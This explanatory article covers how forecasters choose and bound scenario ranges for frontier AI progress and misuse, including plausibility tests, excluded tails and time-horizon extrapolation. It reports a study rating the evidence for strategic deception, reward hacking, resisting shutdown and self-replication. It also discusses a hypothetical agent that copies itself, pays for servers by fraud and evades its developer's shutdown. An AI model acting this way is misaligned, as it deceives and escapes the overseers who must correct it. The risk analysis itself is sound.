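# How scenario ranges for frontier AI capability and misuse forecasts are bounded and chosen

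## What is a scenario range, and what counts as plausible?

A scenario range is the set of futures, or of input values, that a forecast covers, from its lowest bound to its highest. Anyone who forecasts the progress of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time), or the harm people could do with it, has to choose a range before calculating anything. Whatever lies outside that range cannot affect the result. Forecasters mostly justify their choice by saying they kept to plausible cases. This justification is weaker than it sounds because "plausible" has at least three working meanings, and whether a harm that has never happened before counts as plausible depends on which one they use.

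### Forecasts, scenarios and ranges

A forecast attaches probabilities to what will happen. In a large 2023 survey, AI researchers put the median date for machines that outperform people at every task at 2047, meaning roughly that they thought an earlier and a later date equally likely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compares that figure with prediction markets and with models based on trends in computing power, whose central estimates for broadly human-level AI fall in the 2030s.

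A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, and it doesn't need a probability. Defence planners, for example, prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is. Sarma and colleagues want governments to plan for AI the same way and to pick cases that are "plausible, consequential, and challenging".

Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, examined more than 400 full and partial definitions of the word and found a good deal of agreement, despite decades of complaints from people who work with scenarios that nobody can define it. By the shared definition, a scenario is a story about the future that refers to outside forces, is both possible and plausible, and belongs to a set of meaningful alternatives. Because plausibility is part of the definition, analysts who report having "considered several scenarios" have already applied a filter, whether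 or not they mention it.

A range can cover inputs or outcomes, and the two can differ so much in width that a seemingly small decision about an input determines most of the outcome. Suppose the computing power behind the largest AI models grows between twofold and fourfold a year. The top of that input range is only double the bottom, but after five years total growth is between 32-fold and 1,024-fold, so the top of the outcome range is 32 times the bottom. Multiplying several uncertain inputs also widens the range. If between 100 and 1,000 people attempt some crime with AI, and each has between a 1% and a 5% chance of success, the expected number of successes runs from 1 to 50.

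The number of scenarios also grows quickly with each added parameter. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI governance, describes a scenario as a combination of parameter values. For example, three possible dates for human-level AI and three levels of difficulty in making it safe give nine scenarios. In a study the group reviews, Kilian and colleagues listed 14 parameters with a total of 47 values, which combine into 15,116,544 scenarios. That is too many to examine one at a time, so some have to be screened out, or removed before analysis. Kilian and colleagues used expert forecasts and a computer method to narrow them to four.

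### Intervals, tails and deep uncertainty

A forecaster who gives a 90% interval names two values and believes there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between them. For example, a forecaster might give an interval of 10 to 100 hours for the longest software job an AI agent can reliably finish next year, measured by how long the job would take a skilled person. The remaining 10% is usually split into 5% below 10 hours and 5% above 100. These unlikely outer parts of the distribution are its tails. The upper end of the interval is not a maximum, though it is easy to mistake for one. The interval gives no information about how far a tail stretches, so 110 hours and 10,000 hours both count as "above 100".

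The upper tail could include a capability jump, a gain in what AI systems can do that is much larger than the recent trend implies. For example, the length of job that AI agents can finish might double every six months until a single new model multiplies it by ten.

Misuse is people deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as when a fraudster has a chatbot write thousands of personalised scam messages. Uplift is the harm that AI adds, measured as the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the number or scale of attacks, compared with what the same people would manage without it. If 2 in 100 amateur fraudsters succeed unaided and 5 in 100 succeed with a chatbot, the uplift is three percentage points.

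Sometimes nobody can draw the distribution. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines deep uncertainty as a state in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, which probabilities to give its key variables, or how to value the outcomes. For example, two analysts who disagree about whether more computing power will keep producing better AI have no shared model to put numbers into. AI seems to fit this definition. Sarma and colleagues, in another RAND report, observe that even people with the same professional background, employer and evidence often disagree widely about how soon advanced AI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) argues that planners in such conditions have to plan for the whole spread of forecasts, not just the most likely one. This does not settle where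 the spread should stop.

### Possible, plausible, probable

In *(Im)Plausibility2*, the philosopher Nordmann orders the relevant terms from least to most strict. Something is logically possible if it involves no contradiction, and physically possible if it also breaks no law of nature. A mountain of gold the size of Manhattan is possible in both senses but technically impossible, since no human capability could produce it. Something technically possible is feasible if it also fits the money, law and infrastructure of the actual world. It is plausible if people can also imagine it with some ease and would not be "terribly surprised" if it came about. Horse-drawn public buses are feasible, since they existed in the past, but not plausible today. Nordmann places probability after plausibility, because analysts first decide that something deserves serious attention and then ask how likely it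 is. He adds that many things that are now real once looked implausible.

Forecasts of new technology face a further difficulty, which Nordmann calls plausibility squared. A claim about what people would do with a much more capable AI system requires judging both whether that system will exist and what would happen if it did. For example, arresting people before they commit crimes would make sense in a world with mind-reading machines, but it is doubtful that such machines will exist. Nordmann advises stating the assumption openly or restricting the claim to trends already under way. The second option has a drawback for AI forecasts, because it excludes capability jumps from the range by definition.

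In practice, analysts who screen scenarios fall back on one of three standards.

Internal coherence is the loosest test of plausibility. A scenario passes if its parts do not contradict each other. It fails if, for example, only one company has advanced AI but five companies are racing each other with it. The test rules out impossible combinations, but internally consistent science fiction also passes.

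A minimum probability is a stricter and seemingly more rigorous test. The analyst sets a cut-off, say one in a million, and drops any scenario less likely than that. But the result depends on how finely the analyst divides the future into scenarios. Because the probabilities of mutually exclusive scenarios add up to one, at most a million of them can each reach one in a million. The cut-off would therefore remove at least fourteen million of Kilian and colleagues' fifteen million combinations, whatever the world is like. If the same combinations were merged into four broad families, probably all four would meet the cut-off. A cut-off is meaningful only for classes of events of a stated breadth, and even then the combined probability of the dropped scenarios may be high.

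The remaining standard is based on evidence and has two versions, which place the burden of proof on opposite sides. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek and colleagues, 2013) counts a scenario as sufficiently plausible if there is enough evidence to consider it "occurrable", so whoever wants to include the scenario must supply that evidence. The more permissive version keeps a scenario unless someone who wants to exclude it can supply enough evidence to rule it out. The two versions converge when data is plentiful, but when it is scarce, the second can keep a scenario that the first excludes on the same facts.

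Analysts often blend these standards. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) has judges rate the plausibility of AI harms in the United States in 2029 on a scale from 1 to 5. A 2 means the harm is conceivable but its mechanism is weak or unsupported, a 3 means it is coherent but depends on several optimistic assumptions, and a 4 means it is consistent with observed trends. The instructions describe the whole scale as a measure of likelihood. A reader who sees a 2 cannot tell whether the judge thought the harm was improbable or just poorly explained.

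### Likelihood and the knowledge behind it

In *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context*, Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage (2022) reviewed how risk analysts use the word "plausibility" and concluded that it combines how likely an event is with how good the knowledge behind that judgment is. To resolve the ambiguity, they recommend stating both explicitly, giving the likelihood as an imprecise probability (a range such as "between 1% and 10%") and rating the strength of knowledge separately.

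A low probability is a poor reason to drop a scenario when the estimate rests on weak knowledge. For example, forecasters might give two scenarios a probability of 1% each, one based on thousands of recorded cases of online fraud and the other on a guess about an AI system that does not exist yet. New evidence will hardly change the fraud estimate, but it could easily move the guess to 20% or to nearly zero.

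### Should plausibility be a filter at all?

The practical reason to filter scenarios is that attention and money are limited, and a society that tried to guard against every imaginable risk would run out of both. Many scenario planners argue that plausibility is a better filter than probability. In their view, probability ties people to past frequencies and to a list of outcomes that must be complete in advance, while plausibility allows for futures to which nobody can assign a number. But Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, found no consensus on what the criterion means or how to apply it. Schools of scenario planning have long been divided over which of the two to use, but Ramírez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, regard the either/or choice as unproductive and propose combining them.

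In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (2025), Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues tested whether asking for "plausible" values stretches people's thinking. They showed 264 British and other English-speaking graduates diagrams of the forces behind COVID-19 deaths in England and house prices in the UK, with the current figure for each. Participants then gave a high and a low future value, which had to be "probable" for one group, "plausible" for another and "surprising" for the third.

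With the simpler diagrams, the average gap between high and low house prices was about £66,000 for "probable", £100,000 for "plausible" and £174,000 for "surprising". With the more complex diagrams, it was £85,000 for "probable", £83,000 for "plausible" and £213,000 for "surprising". Across both kinds of diagram, "plausible" gave slightly wider ranges than "probable" for house prices, but not significantly wider ranges for COVID-19 deaths. "Surprising" gave significantly wider ranges than either word for both subjects.

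The house-price result is more reliable than the one for COVID-19 deaths. For deaths, a few enormous answers account for much of the "surprising" average, and with the complex diagrams that average was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one. The participants were also lay people working alone online for about twenty minutes, whereas real scenario exercises bring experts together for days. And a wider range is not necessarily more accurate. Still, the finding is a problem for anyone who relies on the word "plausible" to bring in extreme cases, because most of these participants seem to have taken it to mean "fairly likely".

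### A rubric built on evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most explicit attempt to apply an evidence standard to AI. Loss of control means that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues avoid probabilities because they think nobody could justify the numbers. They judge plausibility by the quality and direction of the evidence.

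The paper covers 19 empirical studies and eight properties that are necessary for loss of control according to published threat models. Three authors independently rated each study on whether its test measures the property it targets, whether it covers all of that property, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They answered each question with "reasonable", "caution" or "insufficient", and settled differences by majority vote. A study's verdict is speculative if any answer is "insufficient". Otherwise, the verdict is weakly plausible or weakly implausible if most answers are "caution", and highly plausible or highly implausible if most are "reasonable", depending on the direction of the finding.

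The verdicts for each property then follow from the studies on it. One highly plausible study is enough for a "highly plausible" property, provided no credible study points the other way. Evenly matched contrary evidence makes the property speculative. Uuk and colleagues arrived at these verdicts:

| Property | What it means | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Inducing false beliefs in pursuit of some other outcome | Weakly plausible |
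| Reward hacking | Exploiting flaws in the measure that training rewards | Weakly plausible |
| Agency | Making and carrying out plans autonomously | Weakly plausible |
| Goal misgeneralization | Pursuing an unintended goal that happened to work in training | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | Changing people's minds | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | Resisting shutdown | Weakly plausible |
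| Situational awareness | Knowing and using facts about itself and its circumstances | Weakly implausible |
| Autonomous replication | Making and maintaining copies of itself | Speculative |

"Weakly plausible" here means that supporting evidence exists but has serious gaps, not that a scenario is unlikely. The gaps are most often due to tests taking place in artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues treat weak evidence as a reason to gather better evidence, not to dismiss a scenario. The studies cover only systems available up to mid-2025, so the verdicts describe an older generation of AI.

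The rubric's great merit is that anyone can inspect and change its rules, and some verdicts do change as a result. Situational awareness becomes highly implausible under stricter scoring and could become weakly plausible under more generous scoring. The rubric also loses some information at the bottom of its scale, where a study that demonstrates a dangerous behaviour in an unconvincing set-up gets the same "speculative" label as an equally flawed study that finds nothing. More fundamentally, the rubric grades tests rather than how likely a danger is, so a danger that is easy to study in a laboratory will score higher than an equally likely one that isn't. The rubric is therefore a good guide to where research is missing, but it would be a bad cut-off.

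### A hard case

In one scenario, an AI agent copies itself onto outside servers, pays for them through fraud, and keeps spreading after its developer tries to shut it down, until it has done lasting damage across a whole country. Harm on that scale has no precedent. The mechanism is clear enough to write down in steps, but there is little data. Uuk and colleagues had two studies on autonomous replication, and their findings pointed in opposite directions.

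The scenario easily passes the coherence test. Under a minimum probability, the result depends on an estimate that nobody can defend. If one analyst guesses one in a hundred and another guesses one in a hundred thousand, a cut-off of one in ten thousand includes the scenario for the first and excludes it for the second. Under the evidence standard, two conflicting studies are probably not enough to show that the harm is "occurrable", and certainly not enough to rule it out, so the result depends on who bears the burden of proof.

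Nordmann warns against keeping every scenario. A particle collider might conceivably create a black hole that swallows the Earth, but he considers this implausible, however vast the consequence. That seems right, but the approach of Glette-Iversen and colleagues shows why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the self-copying agent. Well-tested physics supports a low probability for the black hole, while we would have very little basis for assigning one to the agent. The agent scenario should therefore have a wide probability band labelled "weak knowledge" and stay in the range until somebody learns more.

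Uuk and colleagues think that strong evidence may be unattainable for the most dangerous properties, because no responsible laboratory would let a system spread across the open internet to see whether it can. A rule that requires such evidence would exclude scenarios involving these properties indefinitely. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) suggests tracing the causal path from hazard to harm, which at least isolates steps that researchers can test safely, such as whether an agent can rent a server.

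*Dark Speculation* (2025) goes further and proposes systematically writing out hypothetical catastrophes, then assigning losses and probabilities to each. It cites American insurers, who are already required by law to estimate losses from kinds of terrorist attacks that have never occurred. The comparison is limited because insurers can estimate losses from an unprecedented bombing using what engineers know about how explosives damage buildings, whereas the damage from the self-copying agent is about as uncertain as its likelihood.

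## What does leaving out an unlikely event do to a forecast?

Leaving an event out of a forecast sets its probability to zero, even if the forecaster only believes it is low. How much this matters depends on what the forecast is for. Omitting a rare event can barely change the estimated chance that something goes wrong but remove most of the expected harm.

### The missing share of the loss

Suppose AI-assisted crime can cause three kinds of event in some country, with the invented probabilities and costs below. The expected yearly loss from each event is its probability times its cost.

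| Event | Chance per year | Cost if it happens | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large bank fraud | 10% | $100 million | $10 million |
| Shutdown of a hospital network | 1% | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Long national power cut | 0.1% | $100 billion | $100 million |

The total is $130 million a year. An analyst who drops every event with a yearly chance below 1% excludes only the power cut, but the total falls by 77%, to $30 million.

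The same exclusion hardly changes the chance of at least one of these events happening in a given year. If the events are independent, that chance falls from 10.99% to 10.9%. Someone setting a budget for prevention still needs to include the power cut, but someone who only wants to know whether any of these events will happen next year can ignore it.

The mistake is unlikely to become obvious soon. There is a 99% chance that no such power cut will happen in the next ten years. If none does, losses will average around $30 million a year, and the analyst who left it out will look more accurate than a colleague who included it.

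Including the power cut means using a probability that nobody knows well. If it is 0.01%, the total is $40 million, and if it is 0.5%, the total is $530 million. That range is uncomfortably wide to report, but an analyst who reports $30 million is also guessing, by treating the probability of the power cut as zero.

### Many small exclusions

When analysts apply a cut-off to each scenario separately, they can also exclude many small risks that add up to a large one. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there are 100 independent scenarios, each with a 0.05% chance of happening in a given year. A cut-off of 0.1% removes them all. The chance that none of them happens in a year is 0.9995^100, or about 95.1%, so the chance of at least one is about 4.9%. Over ten years, that chance rises to about 39%.

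Real scenarios for AI misuse are probably not independent, because a single capability jump could make many of them more likely at once. In the extreme case where all 100 always happen together, the yearly chance of any of them is 0.05%, but all 100 harms would arrive in the same year. Dependence changes how the harm clusters, but the expected number of missed events is 0.05 a year either way. Misuse models that count only some routes to harm therefore give lower bounds on the risk.

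### When the reason for the exclusion is wrong

So far the probabilities have been given. In practice they come from arguments, and arguments can contain mistakes. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they are really calculating its probability if their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. Then:

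P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here P(X|A) means the probability of X given that A is true. Suppose experts put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Their argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being seriously flawed, and if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The second half of the formula is then a thousandth of a thousandth, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that they made a mistake.

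Expert analyses are probably flawed more often than one time in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also give the example of Castle Bravo, an American nuclear test in 1954. Its designers predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model ignored the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons.

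Ord and colleagues' main test case is particle colliders, which Nordmann used as an example of an implausible danger. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States began operating, physicists put the chance that it would produce a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error at each step would give about a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. The argument did have a gap, because it relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had never destroyed the Earth, and nobody would be around to observe it if they had. The collider ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this, and their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion. The episode is good evidence that expert safety arguments can be flawed, but it gives little evidence of how likely a disaster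 is when they are, which Ord and colleagues concede is the hardest number to estimate.

An extremely small probability is not much reassurance by itself. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ of a black-hole disaster at its Large Hadron Collider. No single argument is reliable enough to justify that number. The better reason to dismiss the risk is that physicists have several arguments against it, each of which still applies if the previous one fails. If three independent arguments each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, all three would be wrong only one time in a billion.

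Uncertainty about an argument is as likely to mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher when experts put the risk at 50%. But when they put it at one in a billion, the true risk could be far higher and only slightly lower. Correcting for this matters even if the correction is probably wrong. If there is a 90% chance that Ord and colleagues are wrong and the experts' one in a billion should stand, the weighted average of the two estimates is still about one in ten million.

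When analysts screen out a scenario as impossible, they set P(X|A) to zero, but the other half of the formula still covers the chance that their reasoning is wrong. Suppose an analyst rules out a self-copying AI agent for next year. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is wrong, and a 1% chance that the agent would then cause a national disaster, the probability of the disaster is 0.1%. The power cut that made up most of the loss in the table had the same probability.

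### When an exclusion does no harm

Many exclusions are harmless, some because the event is too small to matter. An event with a 0.1% chance of costing $1 million adds $1,000 a year to the total of $130 million. Ord and colleagues say of their own correction that an extra one-in-a-million chance deserves further thought if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

Leaving out an event is also harmless if including it would not change the decision. Suppose a safeguard would halve all the losses in the table and costs $5 million a year. It is worth buying whether the expected loss is $30 million without the power cut or $130 million with it. If the safeguard costs $40 million instead, leaving out the power cut changes the decision, because the expected saving is $15 million without it and $65 million with it.

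Finally, a broader scenario may already cover the one that the forecaster drops. If a forecaster estimates the chance of a successful cyberattack on a hospital from records of all such attacks, dropping a separate scenario in which the attackers clone a doctor's voice does no harm. But if the forecaster reached the total by adding up a list of methods, removing one leaves out its share of the risk. Past records also don't cover methods that nobody has used yet.

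### Detailed stories and long lists

There are also good arguments for leaving scenarios out. One is that adding detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. Under the conjunction rule, two events cannot be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that people readily break this rule. They described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination, to 142 students. Of these, 85% judged "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" more probable than "bank teller", although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

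Professional forecasters made the same kind of error. At a forecasting congress in 1982, one group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Russian invasion of Poland. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. In a similar test, students estimated a 2.2% chance of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and a 3.1% chance of a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood. Detail probably makes a story about an AI catastrophe seem more likely in the same way.

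Using language models to forecast only partly solves this problem. *OptimismBench* (2026) tested five models on the conjunction rule. In English, three of them, including Claude Opus 4.6, never broke it, and the worst broke it 10% of the time. In some other languages, two of those three made occasional errors, and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke the rule 15% of the time in Chinese. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found many other contradictions in *Dutch Books for Language Models*. They asked models for the probabilities of related events based on stock returns, then calculated the guaranteed profit from betting against the answers. Adding irrelevant details could increase that profit by an order of magnitude.

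These results give more reason to distrust the probability that people attach to a detailed story than to remove the story from the range. A forecaster can estimate the probability of the broad outcome, such as a long power cut from any cause, and use the story only to show one way it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible. They also describe an error in the opposite direction, in which people who judge by scenarios favour outcomes that follow from one chain of likely steps over equally probable outcomes that can come about in many unlikely ways. Such people would underestimate the combined risk from the 100 scenarios at 0.05% each.

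Long lists cause a related problem. Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) holds that an event seems more probable when its description spells out its parts. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (1995), Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues told 52 physicians about a man hospitalized with a heart attack and asked each for the probability of one of four outcomes. The average answers were 14% for dying in hospital, 26% for dying later within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living longer. Only one of these outcomes can happen, but the averages add up to 164%. Experts who estimate a dozen AI disasters separately could easily overestimate in the same way.

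Short lists also distort judgment. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980), in *Facts vs. Fears*, describe an experiment in which people divided the causes of a car failing to start among six named categories and "all other problems". Some participants saw only three of the six. Judging by the answers of those who saw the full list, "other" should have risen from 7.8% to 46.8%, but it only doubled. Car mechanics with about 15 years' experience did almost as badly. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* found that people who knew more about the subject adjusted better, but still not enough. A forecaster who replaces some scenarios with "other" will therefore probably give it too low a probability.

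When four outcomes are mutually exclusive, a total of 164% is clearly an error, and the forecaster can scale the answers down to 100%. A list of AI harms has no such check because several can happen in the same year, so the forecaster needs a separate estimate for the whole category to compare with the sum.

Attention is also limited, and discussing a remote hazard can mislead people. Slovic and colleagues note that talking about a danger makes it easier to imagine, which makes it seem riskier whatever the evidence. They report that leading researchers in genetic engineering soon regretted publicising the remote risk of contamination by newly created organisms. These are good reasons to study only a few scenarios in depth and to present them carefully, but they don't justify giving the rest zero probability. A forecast could cover the rest in a single row, such as "at least one of 100 other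 events, about 5% a year", which would take almost no time to read.

### Tiny probabilities of enormous harms

The argument for a cut-off that is hardest to answer is that, if harm has no upper limit, a minute probability can outweigh everything else in an expected-loss calculation. If the table included an invented event with a one-in-a-trillion yearly chance of causing a billion trillion dollars of harm, that event's expected loss would be $1 billion a year, nearly eight times the total for the other three events. If its chance were one in a quadrillion, its expected loss would be only $1 million a year. No evidence could tell these two probabilities apart, so the whole calculation would depend on a made-up number.

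Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment discussed by Yudkowsky in 2007 and Bostrom in 2009. A stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an enormous reward in return. However unlikely the stranger is to keep the promise, a large enough reward would make handing over the wallet look like the better bet.

*Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a series of choices that each look sensible but together lead to an absurd result. Someone receives repeated offers, each of which makes their future happy life ten times longer and lowers their chance of getting it by 0.1%. If they stop after ten offers, they have a 99% chance of ten billion years. If they accept about 50,000, their chance of getting the longer life is below one in 10²¹, and they will almost certainly die soon.

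A cut-off would prevent this, but it would have to be far lower than those forecasters use. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks without anyone calling them irrational. A power cut with a 0.1% chance of happening is a thousand times more likely than that. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the objection is irrelevant to AI because the claimed probabilities of disaster are "very far from tiny". Many published estimates of the overall danger fit that description, although sceptics dispute them. Any one detailed scenario must be less likely than disaster overall.

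The model-error formula raises the probability of anything that experts dismiss. But even if a solid safety argument leaves a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, acting can still be reasonable, because not acting may carry an equal risk. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody can prove that this won't destroy the world, but there is no plausible mechanism by which it would, and not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out.

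The self-copying agent is different because people can describe how it would cause harm, and releasing such a system makes that harm more likely. The case of advanced AI as a whole is less one-sided, since a system that might help someone start a pandemic might also help stop one. An analyst who counts unlikely harms from AI therefore has to count equally unlikely benefits, or the estimate of net harm will be too high.

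## How do quantitative models bound the pace of AI progress?

A quantitative model of AI progress takes a few uncertain inputs, such as how fast computing power is growing, and calculates a date or a level of capability from them. The result is limited both by the input ranges, which modellers usually publish, and by the equations. A model that assumes steady growth gives no probability to a stall or a sudden jump, however wide its input ranges are. Most published models extrapolate past performance, estimate how much computing power human-level AI would need, or simulate AI speeding up AI research, and some combine these methods.

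### Extrapolating the time horizon

The best-known trend is in the 50% time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI system completes half the time. METR has AI agents attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then fits a curve that shows how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A 12-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the agent can work unattended.

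Extrapolating the trend takes only a starting horizon and a doubling time. If the horizon is H now and doubles every d months, then after t months it is H × 2^(t/d). Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. December 2030 is 58 months later. With a working year of 2,000 hours, three doubling times give these results:

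| Doubling time | Doublings by December 2030 | Time horizon in December 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 4.8 | About 340 hours (two working months) |
| 7 months | 8.3 | About 3,700 hours (nearly two working years) |
| 4 months | 14.5 | About 280,000 hours (some 140 working years) |

A threefold range in doubling times produces a roughly 800-fold range in results. Uncertainty about the starting point matters much less than uncertainty about the doubling time. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so with a seven-month doubling time the result for 2030 would be between about 1,700 and 21,000 hours, a factor of 12.

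Even the factor of 800 understates the range of possible outcomes, because the formula behind every row keeps the doubling time constant for almost five years. If the horizon doubled every seven months until December 2027 and then stopped growing because a war cut off the supply of chips, it would be about 106 hours in 2030, less than a third of the lowest figure in the table. A new training method that shortened each doubling would push the result above the highest figure.

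METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* why it chose an exponential curve. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which accelerates until it becomes infinite on a fixed date. METR also rejects a logistic curve, which rises and then levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so tiny differences in the data would produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

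These data are not enough to estimate a ceiling, but there could still be one, because the same measurements would fit the early part of a curve that levels off next year. People who extrapolate the exponential leave out a plateau because they can't estimate it, not because they think it's unlikely.

### Which doubling times do the measurements allow?

The bounds depend heavily on which models the analyst includes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which expanded the set of tasks from 170 to 228, gives three doubling times. The last column shows each one applied to the same 12-hour starting point.

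| Models included | Doubling time | Confidence interval | Horizon in December 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days (older task set) | About 6,100 hours (three working years) |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days | About 136,000 hours (68 working years) |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | None given | About 11 million hours (some 5,500 working years) |

A 12-month doubling time is slower than anything METR has measured, so it would require a marked slowdown. A seven-month doubling time fits the full record but not the data since 2023. Four months fits the data since 2023, but the range extends to faster growth because the doubling time since 2024 is closer to three months. METR rounds 196 days to seven months, which alone accounts for the difference between 6,100 hours here and 3,700 in the earlier table.

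Forecasts based on recent models reflect current training methods, but a period of fast growth may not last. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. Developers could increase that share very quickly while it was small, but it can't exceed the whole budget.

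*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results from 26 AI systems to estimate how hard METR's tasks are for AI rather than for people. Difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and tasks that take about 30. Extending a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. METR put GPT-4's horizon at about 4 minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's at an hour, so the leading models passed through the easier range between 2023 and early 2025. A trend that includes this period may overstate the pace of later progress. But Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after a model with a five-hour horizon, which doesn't suggest a slowdown.

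The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for error in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time itself could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

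Measurements of AI time horizons are weakest for long tasks, where forecasters most need them. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that it thinks take eight hours or more, and estimated the times for the rest. Since May 2026, METR has warned on its measurements page that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Forecast ranges can fail quickly in these conditions. In January 2026, Cotra gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. Within two months, she judged this forecast much too conservative.

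METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds far longer and more open-ended tasks and finds that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. Models did worse on work that needs judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

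It is unclear how much a horizon measured on tidy, automatically graded tasks reveals about ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolation of METR's trend with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI use inside their companies. For the best models on 1 September 2026, the extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam estimates horizons of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data and 9 minutes from Google's, which are 133 and 177 times shorter. Some of the gap may come from Naam's conversion between different measures, or from tasks in the company data that nobody could have completed. But METR says its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, so economic forecasts based on the trend need an additional range for that difference.

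### Models built on computing power

An older approach estimates when developers will be able to afford the training run that human-level AI requires. The modeller assigns probability distributions to the computing power required, the growth of spending, the price of chips and the efficiency of training methods. The computing requirement is by far the hardest of these to bound, since nobody has trained such a system.

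Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020) took its bounds from biology. The estimate near the bottom of the range, roughly 10²⁴ operations, is the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood. The estimate at the top, roughly 10⁴¹, is all the computation performed by animals' nervous systems over evolutionary history. Cotra reasoned that because evolution produced human intelligence, a search on that scale ought to be enough. She weighted these and several intermediate estimates by judgment and arrived at a median date of about 2050. The range spans seventeen orders of magnitude, but all of it depends on the assumption that enough computing power will produce the capability.

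Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) added a feedback loop in which AI gradually takes over the work of improving AI and chips. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change this model's inputs and shows the results for 10,000 randomly drawn sets of inputs. It also repeats the exercise with a more aggressive distribution for the computing power required, a contested input that can justify a second forecast.

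### Physical limits on training runs

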